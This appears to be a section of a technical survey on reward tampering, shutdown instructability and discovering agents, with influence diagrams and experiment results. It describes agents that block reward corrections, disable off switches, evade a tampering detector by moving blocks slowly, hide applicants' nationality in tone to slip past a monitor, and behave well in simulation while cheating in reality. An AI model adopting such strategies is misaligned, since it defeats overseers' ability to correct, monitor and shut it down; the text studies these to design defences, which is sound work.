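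### Judging plans by the current reward function

A simpler version with invented numbers shows how to remove this incentive. The agent has ten steps and can deliver one diamond or one rock at each. The reward function gives 1 for a diamond and 0 for a rock. The agent can also use one step to rewrite the function so that it gives 10 for each rock.

Delivering ten diamonds earns 10. Rewriting the reward function and then delivering nine rocks earns 90, so an agent that maximises its observed reward will tamper. If the agent instead judges both plans by the reward function it has at the start, the diamonds are worth 10 and the rocks nothing, so it will not tamper. Delivering diamonds after the rewrite would also score lower, because the agent would have time for only nine.

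Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this remedy in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Everitt and colleagues call it current-RF optimization, where RF stands for "reward function". At each step $k$, the agent:

1. predicts the states that each possible plan would lead to;
2. scores those states with the reward function as it stands at step $k$;
3. takes the first action of the best plan;
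4. plans again at the next step, using whatever reward function it has by then.

With $m$ as the last step, the objective changes from

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_t) \quad \text{to} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_k)$$

This removes the arrows from later settings of the reward function to the rewards, which breaks the path $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$. The current setting still affects the rewards, but the agent can't change it because it comes before the agent's action.

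### When an agent foresees its own change of aim

Judging plans by the current reward function can create a new problem if that function is wrong. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 for a rock and 0 for a diamond, although the designers want diamonds. The user will swap the two values after the first step, unless the agent uses that step to block the correction.

An agent that foresees the effect of the correction predicts that it will switch to diamonds. By its current function, accepting the correction is worth only 1, for the rock it delivers first. Blocking the correction costs a step but leaves nine steps for rocks, which are worth 9. The agent therefore protects its mistaken reward function. The path behind this incentive runs through the agent's own later decision:

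$$A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

Here the first reward function determines $R_3$, even though the second one guides $A_2$.

Another agent might plan as though it would keep collecting rocks even if its reward function changed. It expects to deliver ten rocks if it starts work immediately and nine if it first blocks the correction, so it starts work. The user then corrects the function, and the agent spends the remaining nine steps on diamonds. The agent has no reason to interfere with the correction because its objective leaves out the arrow from $\Theta^R_2$ to $A_2$.

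| Plan | Reward the agent would observe | Value if it foresees the change | Value if it ignores the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a rock and accept the correction | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Block the correction, then deliver rocks | 9 | 9 | 9 |

An ordinary reward maximiser would accept this correction, because diamonds will give it as much reward as rocks did. It would resist a correction that reduced its reward enough.

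Everitt and colleagues call the two designs "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time inconsistency, meaning that the agent's aims change over time. A TI-ignoring agent lets people correct its reward function, but it won't protect the function from accidental damage. The better choice depends on whether resistance to correction or accidental damage is the more important risk.

The guarantee for TI-ignoring agents assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward at each step depends only on the state of the world. The first assumption could fail if other people or systems can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

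Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that common learning algorithms differ in a similar way when a supervisor overrides their actions. Q-learning values each action as if the agent could take the best action next, even when the supervisor will override that choice, so it learns to ignore the supervisor. A related algorithm, Sarsa, can update its estimates in two ways. If it uses the next action the agent actually carries out, it may learn to avoid situations where the supervisor intervenes. If it uses a next action drawn from its own policy, it ignores the overrides, as Q-learning does.

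A developer can therefore change how an agent responds to supervision by changing one part of the learning rule. This change can affect whether the agent accepts shutdown. However, an agent that ignores changes to its actions also won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

### Learning a reward that the agent can't influence

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but doesn't plan for them. Everitt and colleagues' second remedy lets the agent anticipate what it will learn about its task, but prevents it from gaining by steering that learning towards an easier task. They describe two versions.

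In direct learning, the agent maximises the reward the user intends, $\Theta^R_*$, and treats feedback only as evidence about it. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent can't change what determines its reward, because the arrow $\Theta^R_* \to R_t$ replaces the one from the programmed reward function. The agent can still affect the feedback, but the feedback affects reward only by informing the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

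For example, suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. Each item of the right kind is worth 1 and the other kind is worth nothing. If the agent guesses, its ten deliveries are worth 5 on average. If it spends one step asking the user, it can make nine deliveries of the right kind, worth 9. If it forges the user's answer, it also uses a step but learns nothing, so its nine deliveries are worth 4.5 on average.

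This calculation depends on the agent knowing that a forged answer is worthless. The agent never observes $\Theta^R_*$, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to $\Theta^R_*$, and the designer must specify the relationship. Designers often assume that users act more or less rationally to get what they want, but this assumption doesn't hold for feedback that the agent has corrupted. If the designer specifies the relationship incorrectly, the agent could trust forged feedback or dismiss a genuine correction.

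The second version uses the reward function that the user would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. This resembles a path-specific objective, with the reward function held at its value under a default policy. The actual reward function no longer has an arrow to the reward, and the agent's actions can't change the hypothetical function that replaces it. The designer doesn't need to specify how feedback relates to the user's wishes if the agent can learn how the user updates the function. However, if the user makes a correction only because of something the agent has actually done, the agent may ignore it.

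Both versions leave the agent with an incentive to gather information, which could lead it to interrogate the user forcefully. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining either version with the TI-ignoring design, so that the agent doesn't resist if the user replaces the whole learning process.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of sensor readings

An agent with the right reward function could still feed that function false information. In a second grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds the agent sees in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If it fills all four squares with fakes and goes to the goal area, it gets a reward of 4 without moving a real diamond.

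Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should instead depend on what the agent believes about the world. The function becomes $R(B_t; \Theta^R)$, where $B_t$ is the agent's belief. This removes the arrow $O_2 \to R_2$, so observations affect the reward only through the belief. To predict what it will see if the pictures come off, the agent has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. An accurate belief would include no diamonds in the goal area, so the agent would get no reward for the fakes.

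The agent could now gain by changing the model that produces its beliefs. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first model, if applied to the second, would calculate rewards as if the agent had 90% confidence in the other possibility. A TI-considering agent may therefore have reason to resist further training of its model, while a TI-ignoring agent doesn't.

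Even with a stable model, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is possible in principle, but a belief might be the internal state of a neural network, with no labels showing which parts represent rocks and which represent diamonds. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, or its beliefs won't contain that information.

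Alternatively, the reward could depend on the full history of actions and observations, which would show that the agent had tampered with the camera. If a fixed policy reliably does the task, one suitable reward function rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. But a designer who already knew the policy could program it directly.

### Tests with neural networks

Everitt and colleagues gave pseudo-code for these designs but did not train agents with them. The 2021 version of their paper described practical, scalable algorithms as a next step. Several of them also worked on a related remedy, decoupled approval, which was tested by training agents. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes that work.

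*REALab* (2020) is a simulated three-dimensional world that stores an agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent's task is to collect apples, but it can also change its feedback by pushing the blocks.

In decoupled approval, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, taking long-term consequences into account. Training then adjusts only how likely the agent is to choose the rated action. Suppose the action it carries out pushes a block and adds 100 to the rating. The extra 100 goes to the action the agent asked about, which was drawn independently of the push, so on average it doesn't favour any action and training doesn't reinforce the push. This argument assumes that tampering adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about.

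| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients from approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
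| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. With decoupled approval, these methods reduced tampering to the level of an agent whose reward was secure and which disturbed the blocks only by accident. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval itself rather than from decoupling. Because each action was trained only on its own approval, the agent had no reason to create later opportunities to tamper. Without decoupling, however, the agent still tampered when it came across the blocks while collecting apples.

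The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that had trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

The results depend on good approval feedback, which in this experiment came from a neural network trained on the true reward. They also depend on details that a diagram of the objective leaves out. The Q-learning version tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12% when Uesato and colleagues didn't correct for how often the agent asked about each action, even though the feedback was the same.

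### MONA and reward hacks that take several steps

*MONA* applies the same combination of short-sighted training and far-sighted approval to language models. The influence diagram showed that this combination removes any incentive to control later states, so the method targets multi-step reward hacks, in which the agent must combine at least two steps to get the reward.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

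In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the rewrite. In one case, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and questioned the identical finances of an English teacher. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change and was close to the best possible without using nationality.

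A third experiment, Camera Dropbox, involved input tampering in a small grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the released results for neural-network agents, in which ordinary training led to this hack 91.5% of the time and MONA never did.

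MONA's protection weakens if approval depends on what happens after an action. In the loan task, *MONA* tested approval based on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The agent learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary, and the hack returned. *MONA* therefore recommends that overseers judge in advance whether a plan looks good. This conflicts with RLHS, which asks for ratings after a simulated outcome, but the two methods address different problems: RLHS targets misleading individual replies, whereas MONA can't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

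Good approval is also difficult to get without looking at outcomes. Heath replaced the perfect approval signal in Camera Dropbox with simple models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run had no reward hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, while the originals had about a million. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking doesn't establish that learned approval is safe.

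Even perfect oversight limits an agent's performance if the overseer doesn't recognise a brilliant move. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that experts at first took for a mistake, and MONA would probably not have taught it that move. MONA's developers recommend better monitoring for current systems and see the method as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

### Reward hacking in large language models

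Recent surveys treat reward hacking as an existing problem in language models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes it during training and during use, when a model can adapt to feedback even though its parameters stay fixed. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes its spread from final answers to the reasoning that leads to them. One reported remedy is to score a line of reasoning by its lowest-scoring future step instead of adding up the scores, so that good steps can't compensate for a bad one.

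Most of this behavior is reward hacking without reward tampering. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which language models altered files that defined a reward function. The files were not used in the models' actual training, so the experiment showed that models could make such changes, but not that they had corrupted their own training.

Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice the bad behaviour. Among the more principled remedies, MONA has been tried on a large language model, but only in two-step tasks. Decoupled approval has worked with smaller neural networks in a simulated world. Theory and small grid examples are still the main evidence for judging plans by the current reward function, making the learned reward uninfluenceable, and basing the reward on the agent's beliefs.

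These remedies also assume that an agent tampers to get more reward. *Alignment Tampering* is about models that exploit training on human feedback to reinforce other behaviour, such as promoting a brand or spreading political propaganda. Removing the path from tampering to reward wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because higher reward isn't the purpose of the tampering.

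## Checking that a human can shut the system down

If a design still rewards the wrong thing, people need to be able to stop the system. The system may resist being shut down because it can't earn any more reward once it is off, much as some agents protect their reward function from correction. *Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, models this problem as a causal influence diagram and proves that the system won't harm its overseer if certain conditions hold.

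### The shutdown game

Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. Some users value the conversation and others would be better off without it. The diagram contains a path $D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S \dashrightarrow U$, with these nodes:

| Node | Meaning | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| $D_1$ | What the chatbot does before any order, such as manipulating the user | The AI's choice |
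| $H$ | The user's request, where $H=0$ asks for shutdown | The user, following a fixed rule |
| $D_2$ | Whether the chatbot obeys | The AI's choice |
| $S$ | Whether the system is still running, where $S=0$ means it has shut down | Usually $D_2$, but other things can affect it |
| $U$ | The user's utility | Everything that happens to the user |

Here $U$ is what the human values, which may differ from the reward used to train the AI. The user's request is a chance node, so the model can represent users who make mistakes.

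A shutdown button can fail if the chatbot talks the user out of pressing it, opens a new chat window after the user has pressed it, or shuts down but leaves a copy of itself running. To cover the last case, the diagram separates the decision to obey from the shutdown itself, and $S=0$ requires any subagents to have stopped too. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) raises a similar worry that an AI whose main goal is to be turned off might first launch other powerful systems to make sure it stays off.

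Finally, the system might make itself indispensable, so that nobody wants to press the button.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions.

- **Obedience:** the system always shuts down if someone sets the request to "shut down". Formally, $P^\pi(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them on average, given what they observe, $\mathbf{pa}^H$. Formally, $H=0$ whenever $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0} - U \mid \mathbf{pa}^H] > 0$. The system's behaviour must ensure that this holds with probability one.
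- **Caution:** shutting the system down would not leave the human worse off than a neutral level of zero, on average. Formally, $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

Some illustrative numbers show why all three are needed. Suppose half of users value the conversation, which is worth 1 to them and −2 to everyone else. Shutdown is normally worth 0. Users request it exactly when it is their better option, unless the chatbot manipulates them, which reverses their request. (The original example uses −1 instead of −2, so a chatbot that ignored every request would break even.)

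| What the chatbot does | Obedient? | User vigilant? | Cautious? | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone and obeys | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Leaves the user alone but never stops talking | No | Yes | Yes | −0.5 |
| Manipulates the user and obeys | Yes | No | Yes | −1 |
| Makes shutdown cost the user 5 and obeys | Yes | Yes | No | −0.5 |

In the last case, the chatbot might hold the only copy of the user's work. A user who dislikes the conversation loses 2 by continuing and 5 by stopping, so they sensibly don't ask it to stop.

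The proof that the three conditions prevent harm divides what the human might observe into two sets of situations:

1. In some situations, shutdown is better than continuing. Vigilance means that the human requests it, and obedience means that it happens. The human therefore gets the same utility as under shutdown.
2. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as shutdown, so the human does at least as well whether or not the system continues.
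3. Averaging over both sets gives $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}]$.
4. Caution means that the right-hand side is at least zero, so the human's average utility is too.

The guarantee doesn't require the system to be useful, since a system that always shuts down satisfies it, provided that shutdown is harmless. It also doesn't rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. If the benefits outweigh the harm, a vigilant human doesn't have to stop it.

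### Obeying orders or guessing them

Shutdown instructability is a version of corrigibility, a term that Nate Soares and colleagues used in 2015 for an agent's willingness to accept correction. Their definition depends partly on what the agent attempts to do, such as whether it tries to deceive its programmers. Carey and Everitt's depends only on behaviour and its consequences, so testing an agent for shutdown instructability wouldn't require access to its internals.

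Researchers disagree about what else a good definition should include. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition that lets an agent temporarily resist shutdown if it shuts down later, and acknowledges that shutdown instructability avoids this problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) forbids an agent from seeking its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that kind of ban, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage people to stop it. Carey and Everitt's conditions also allow unnecessary shutdowns.

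An agent could instead work out for itself when to shut down. Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the human, whether or not the human asks it to. Together with caution, shutdown alignment also guarantees that the human isn't harmed on average, and it doesn't require constant supervision.

However, it gives the human less control. A chatbot could manipulate its users and still shut down at the right times by reversing their requests to recover what they really want. If a user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would do the opposite of everything they asked.

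Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance are necessary and sufficient to avoid this problem. A policy has both if and only if it does at least as well as shutdown under every change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. The conditions allow no exceptions because if the system could ever disobey, or the human could ever fail to be vigilant, that lapse would be arbitrarily bad under some set of values.

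### What the proposed algorithms secure

*Human Control* assesses three existing methods and proposes a fourth:

| Method | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Only for orders that actually arise, and only if the system is still able to obey | Assumed | Assumed |
| Causal indifference | Yes, if any policy can obey | Assumed | Assumed |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) | Only under strong assumptions | Not secured | Not secured |
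| Constrained optimisation | Required | Required | Required |

Utility indifference pays the agent compensation for being shut down. The agent has a normal reward, $R^N$, and a shutdown reward, $R^S$, which penalises it for continuing after an order to stop. The compensation is

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0]$$

so the agent expects the same total whether or not the order comes. For example, a chatbot that expects to earn 10 by talking also expects 10 if the user shuts it down. It gains nothing by preventing the order.

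In an earlier paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey considers a naive version of the compensating reward, equal to what the agent would expect to receive once it has reached a state where someone might press the button. An agent given this reward may still have reason to avoid those states, or to turn itself into an agent without a button.

Even the better version doesn't ensure that users stay vigilant. Suppose flattery raises the chatbot's expected earnings from 10 to 12. The compensation rises too, so the chatbot flatters its users. If flattered users then fail to request shutdown when they should, the chatbot has undermined their vigilance as a side effect. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the agent manipulates the user and then obeys, which gives the user an average utility of −1/4, worse than if the agent had shut down.

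Utility indifference can also fail to make the agent obedient. The agent makes its first decision as though no shutdown order could come, so it has no reason to keep the button working or to avoid creating subagents it can't stop.

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, fixes the problem with subagents. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^\pi[R^S \mid do(H=0)]$$

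The agent therefore plans for both possible requests, but treats the request as something it can't influence. This is a path-specific objective that ignores the path from the first decision to the request. A subagent that kept running after a shutdown request would incur the penalty, so the agent avoids creating one if the penalty is large enough. But the agent has no reason to keep the human informed, and it chooses the same harmful policy in the counterexample.

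A CIRL agent tries to maximise the human's own utility. It is shutdown aligned if it can work out the human's values, controls whether it shuts down, and knows everything the human has observed, and if the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily. It can fail badly if its model of the human is wrong.

In Carey and Everitt's example, a user wants one of three things, and manipulation may distort their request in one of two ways. The agent manipulates the user and decodes the request according to whichever distortion it thinks more likely. The user's average utility is slightly above 2/3 if the agent is right about the distortion and −2/3 if it is wrong. An agent that obeyed the request without manipulating the user would achieve 2/3 in either case.

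Constrained optimisation searches only among policies that meet all three conditions, then picks the one with the highest reward. It works by definition if such a policy exists. But checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the human's true utility function, and shutdown is meant to protect people when the designer has got their values wrong. A designer who knew that function could train the system to maximise it instead.

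### When people override an agent's actions

A person can also stop a system without its cooperation, for instance by pulling the plug. In the shutdown game, this adds an arrow from the request directly to the shutdown. Obedience is then certain as long as the plug works, but an agent that learns over many steps may find ways to avoid being overridden.

Langlois and Everitt study this with a modified-action Markov decision process, $(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{P}_A)$. $\mathcal{M}$ is the standard model of reinforcement learning, with states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, rewards, and a discount on later rewards. $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ is the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This probability can depend on the whole policy, so the model can represent supervisors who inspect how an agent would behave in other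 states before letting it act. Kenton and colleagues later redrew the diagram to make clear that the agent observes the state before it acts, but not whether someone will override its action.

An agent could avoid overrides by moving to states where they are less likely, for example by disabling an off switch. It could also change its policy so that the supervisor sees no reason to intervene. Either strategy requires a response incentive on the override rule.

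Langlois and Everitt compared Q-learning and two versions of Sarsa with black-box search, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most. The "virtual" version of Sarsa is the one that learns from its own policy's choices, and the "empirical" version learns from the actions carried out. They tested these methods in three small environments:

- In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless it first disables an off switch.
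- In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its later actions are then replaced by random ones.
- In the third, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Doing it properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 or 3. If the agent enters reality, the supervisor first simulates its policy, and aborts the task at a cost of 3 if it cheats in the simulation. The agent ends up in the place it didn't choose 10% of the time.

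| | Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Empirical Sarsa | Black-box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the off switch | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drinks the whisky | Yes | No | No |
| Chosen place for the task | Reality | Simulation | Reality |
| Policy in simulation | Exploit | Exploit | Do the task properly |
| Policy in reality | Exploit | Exploit | Exploit |
| Average reward, calculated from the rules | −2.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

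In the third environment, each method gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Black-box search learned to behave well in simulation and cheat in reality. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to cheat in full view of the supervisor, even though this earned less than the average reward of 1.8 they could have got by doing the task properly. Langlois and Everitt say these two are arguably the most desirable agents, because their behaviour exposes the flaw in the reward. Cheating openly would also make it easier for a human to be vigilant.

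Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of its current action, so it avoided the supervised task but didn't learn to fake good behaviour.

No method handled both the off switch and the whisky correctly. A designer could fix this for Q-learning by recording the action the agent chose, before the whisky changed it, so that drunkenness counts as part of the environment. This fix works only if the change depends on the chosen action and not on the rest of the policy.

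Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn to ignore overrides, but the proof assumes that the agent stores a separate estimate for each state and action and keeps trying every combination indefinitely. Empirical Sarsa may have no stable policy to settle on. They also tested REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, which behaved differently from all the other algorithms, but they left its analysis to future work. Their results may therefore not hold for language models, which developers often train with policy gradients.

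### What the human has to do

Vigilance is the hardest condition to meet. The human must request shutdown whenever shutdown is better on average, given what they have observed and how the system will actually behave. Someone with mistaken beliefs about the system's plans could easily miss a case. The human could avoid missing any by always requesting shutdown, but the system would then be useless. With better information, they can request shutdown less often and still be vigilant.

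Carey and Everitt say that a cautious system that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. But their definition seems to allow this in some cases. Suppose a system benefits nine users in ten by 1 and harms the tenth by 5, but shows them all the same screen. Given that screen, continuing is worth 0.4 on average, so the definition doesn't require any user to request shutdown. All three conditions can hold while a tenth of users are harmed. If the system told those users what was coming, they would stop it, and the average would rise to 0.9.

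Several existing techniques might help people be vigilant. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, the system could learn to explain the consequences of its plans, and researchers could examine its internals for signs of lying. Designers can encourage caution by penalising large or irreversible effects, even without knowing exactly what the human values. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to provide less certainty than their theorem requires.

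Obedience requires less knowledge of human values, but someone still has to define what counts as shutdown. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has delegated its work to other agents might achieve little. Ideally, the system would stop influencing the world and return control to people responsibly.

A guarantee that tolerates small errors would be easier to achieve. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent several separately learned values and proves an upper limit on the probability that it violates any safety condition, including when it creates other agents. The limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned each value and how well it plans, so a designer would still need to know how large the learning and planning errors are.

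## Finding out which parts of a system are agents

Every analysis so far has started from a diagram in which someone had already labelled the decision and utility nodes. The right labels seem obvious for the university's grade predictor, but many machine learning systems have several parts that train one another, and it is harder to say which parts make decisions or what they are trying to achieve. Kenton and colleagues propose a way to find out by experiment.

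"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

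The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as an agent when assuming it has a goal helps us understand its behaviour. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues made this more precise by defining an agent as a system whose behaviour can be described more briefly by referring to a goal. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition considers only what the system actually does, so it might count the rock as an agent. It also fails to recognise an agent that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the choice already has a very short description.

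### A node for every rule

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. Its decision, $D$, is whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse's position, $X$, matches its decision with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise the mouse slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse's utility, $U$, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The diagram is $D \to X \to U$.

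To apply the definition, we need to know what the mouse would do if the ice or the cheese behaved differently. A mechanised causal graph represents such changes by adding a node, called a mechanism, for the rule that governs each variable. The original variables are called object-level variables. Here $\widetilde X$ stands for $p$, $\widetilde U$ stands for $q$, and $\widetilde D$ stands for the mouse's policy.

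Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first rule would change the second. The mouse's graph has arrows $\widetilde X \to \widetilde D$ and $\widetilde U \to \widetilde D$, which run opposite to $D \to X \to U$. The mouse chooses before it moves, but its rule for choosing depends on the rule for how it moves. Arrows between mechanisms can also form loops, for instance when two players adapt to each other's strategies.

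Changing a mechanism is different from changing a variable. Suppose the mouse plays the game every day and learns from earlier days. Carrying it to the left-hand square one day, after it has finished learning, is an object-level intervention, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Making the floor more slippery every day is a mechanism intervention, and the researcher then has to wait until the mouse's behaviour settles before recording its new policy.

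### Recovering the diagram from experiments

The procedure needs a list of variables, a way to measure and change each one, and a way to measure and change each mechanism:

1. Take two nodes, hold every other node fixed, and change the first. If the second ever responds, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Do this for every pair of nodes in both directions.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, say $\widetilde W \to \widetilde V$, make the variables directly downstream of $W$ ignore it. If $\widetilde V$ still responds to $\widetilde W$, then $W$ matters for more than its effects on other variables.
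3. Restore those effects, and make the variables directly downstream of $V$ ignore it instead. If $\widetilde V$ stops responding to $\widetilde W$, it was adapting because of what $V$ affects.
4. If the arrow meets both conditions, mark it as terminal, and label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility.
5. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them. Then remove the mechanisms, which leaves an influence diagram.

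For the mouse, the first step means trying different values of $p$ and $q$. The rules of the game give these results:

| Chance of moving as chosen, $p$ | Chance that the cheese is on the right, $q$ | Average utility of choosing right | Average utility of choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
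| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

Changing either $p$ or $q$ alone changes the best choice, so the policy responds to both mechanisms. The researcher tests whether the mouse values its position for its own sake by making the chance of getting the cheese the same wherever the mouse stands. The mouse then has no reason to respond to $p$, so the arrow from $\widetilde X$ isn't terminal.

Nothing is downstream of $U$, so the second step leaves the mouse's response to $q$ unchanged. In the third step, the researcher makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, and the mouse stops responding to $q$. The arrow from $\widetilde U$ is therefore terminal. The procedure labels $D$ a decision, $U$ a utility and $X$ a chance variable, as in the original diagram.

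The third step excludes rules that change for other reasons. For example, a click predictor trained on past user data would change if users began to react differently. But it would change even if nothing used its predictions, so the procedure doesn't label it a decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Agents must choose optimally after every change of mechanism, and they must not switch between equally good policies without a reason. Only decision rules may adapt because of their consequences. The experimenter must be able to make each variable follow any deterministic function of its parents. Each agent's decisions and utilities must form a connected group of their own.

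For each decision, the proof constructs an experiment that would reveal it. The experimenter makes every variable on the path from the decision to the utility copy the one before it, so the agent chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the last step on the path, and the agent chooses 0.

The last of the five assumptions is the most likely to fail. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the human and the robot share a utility, so the procedure treats them as one agent. In another example, two agents each make a choice that directly affects only the other's utility. The first agent can influence its own utility only through how the second agent's policy responds, and the procedure does not identify the first as an agent.

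### The actor and the critic

The procedure is more useful when people disagree about the diagram. This happened with actor-critic systems, in which an actor follows the advice of a critic that learns to predict reward. The action, $A$, affects the state, $S$, which affects the reward, $R$. The critic's output, $Q$, is a list with one estimate for each action. The actor's utility is the estimate for the action it takes, $Y = Q(A)$, and the critic's utility is higher the closer that estimate is to the real reward:

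$$W = -(R - Y)^2$$

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used this system in 2019 to question whether incentive analysis is reliable. An analyst could reasonably draw only the critic as an agent and treat the actor as part of the environment. In that diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from $Q$ to $W$, so the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on either. But in practice the system tries to influence both.

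Suppose, for example, that action 0 earns a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and action 1 does so in 70%. The critic learns the estimates 0.3 and 0.7, and the actor chooses action 1. If a researcher swaps the effects of the two actions on the state, the critic learns 0.7 and 0.3, and the actor switches to action 0. But if the researcher also keeps the critic's estimates at 0.3 and 0.7, the actor still chooses action 1.

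The critic's rule therefore responds directly to the state's mechanism, while the actor's rule responds only through the critic:

$$\widetilde S \to \widetilde Q \to \widetilde A$$

The full procedure labels both $A$ and $Q$ as decisions, with $Y$ and $W$ as their utilities. Christiano's diagram was wrong because it left out an agent. The incentive analysis still does not work on the corrected diagram, because the test for an instrumental control incentive covers only one agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a version for several agents would have to capture the combined influence of the actor and critic.

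They also give a simpler diagram, $A \to S \to R$, which treats the whole system as one agent that maximises reward. This diagram does admit an instrumental control incentive on the state and the reward, as expected.

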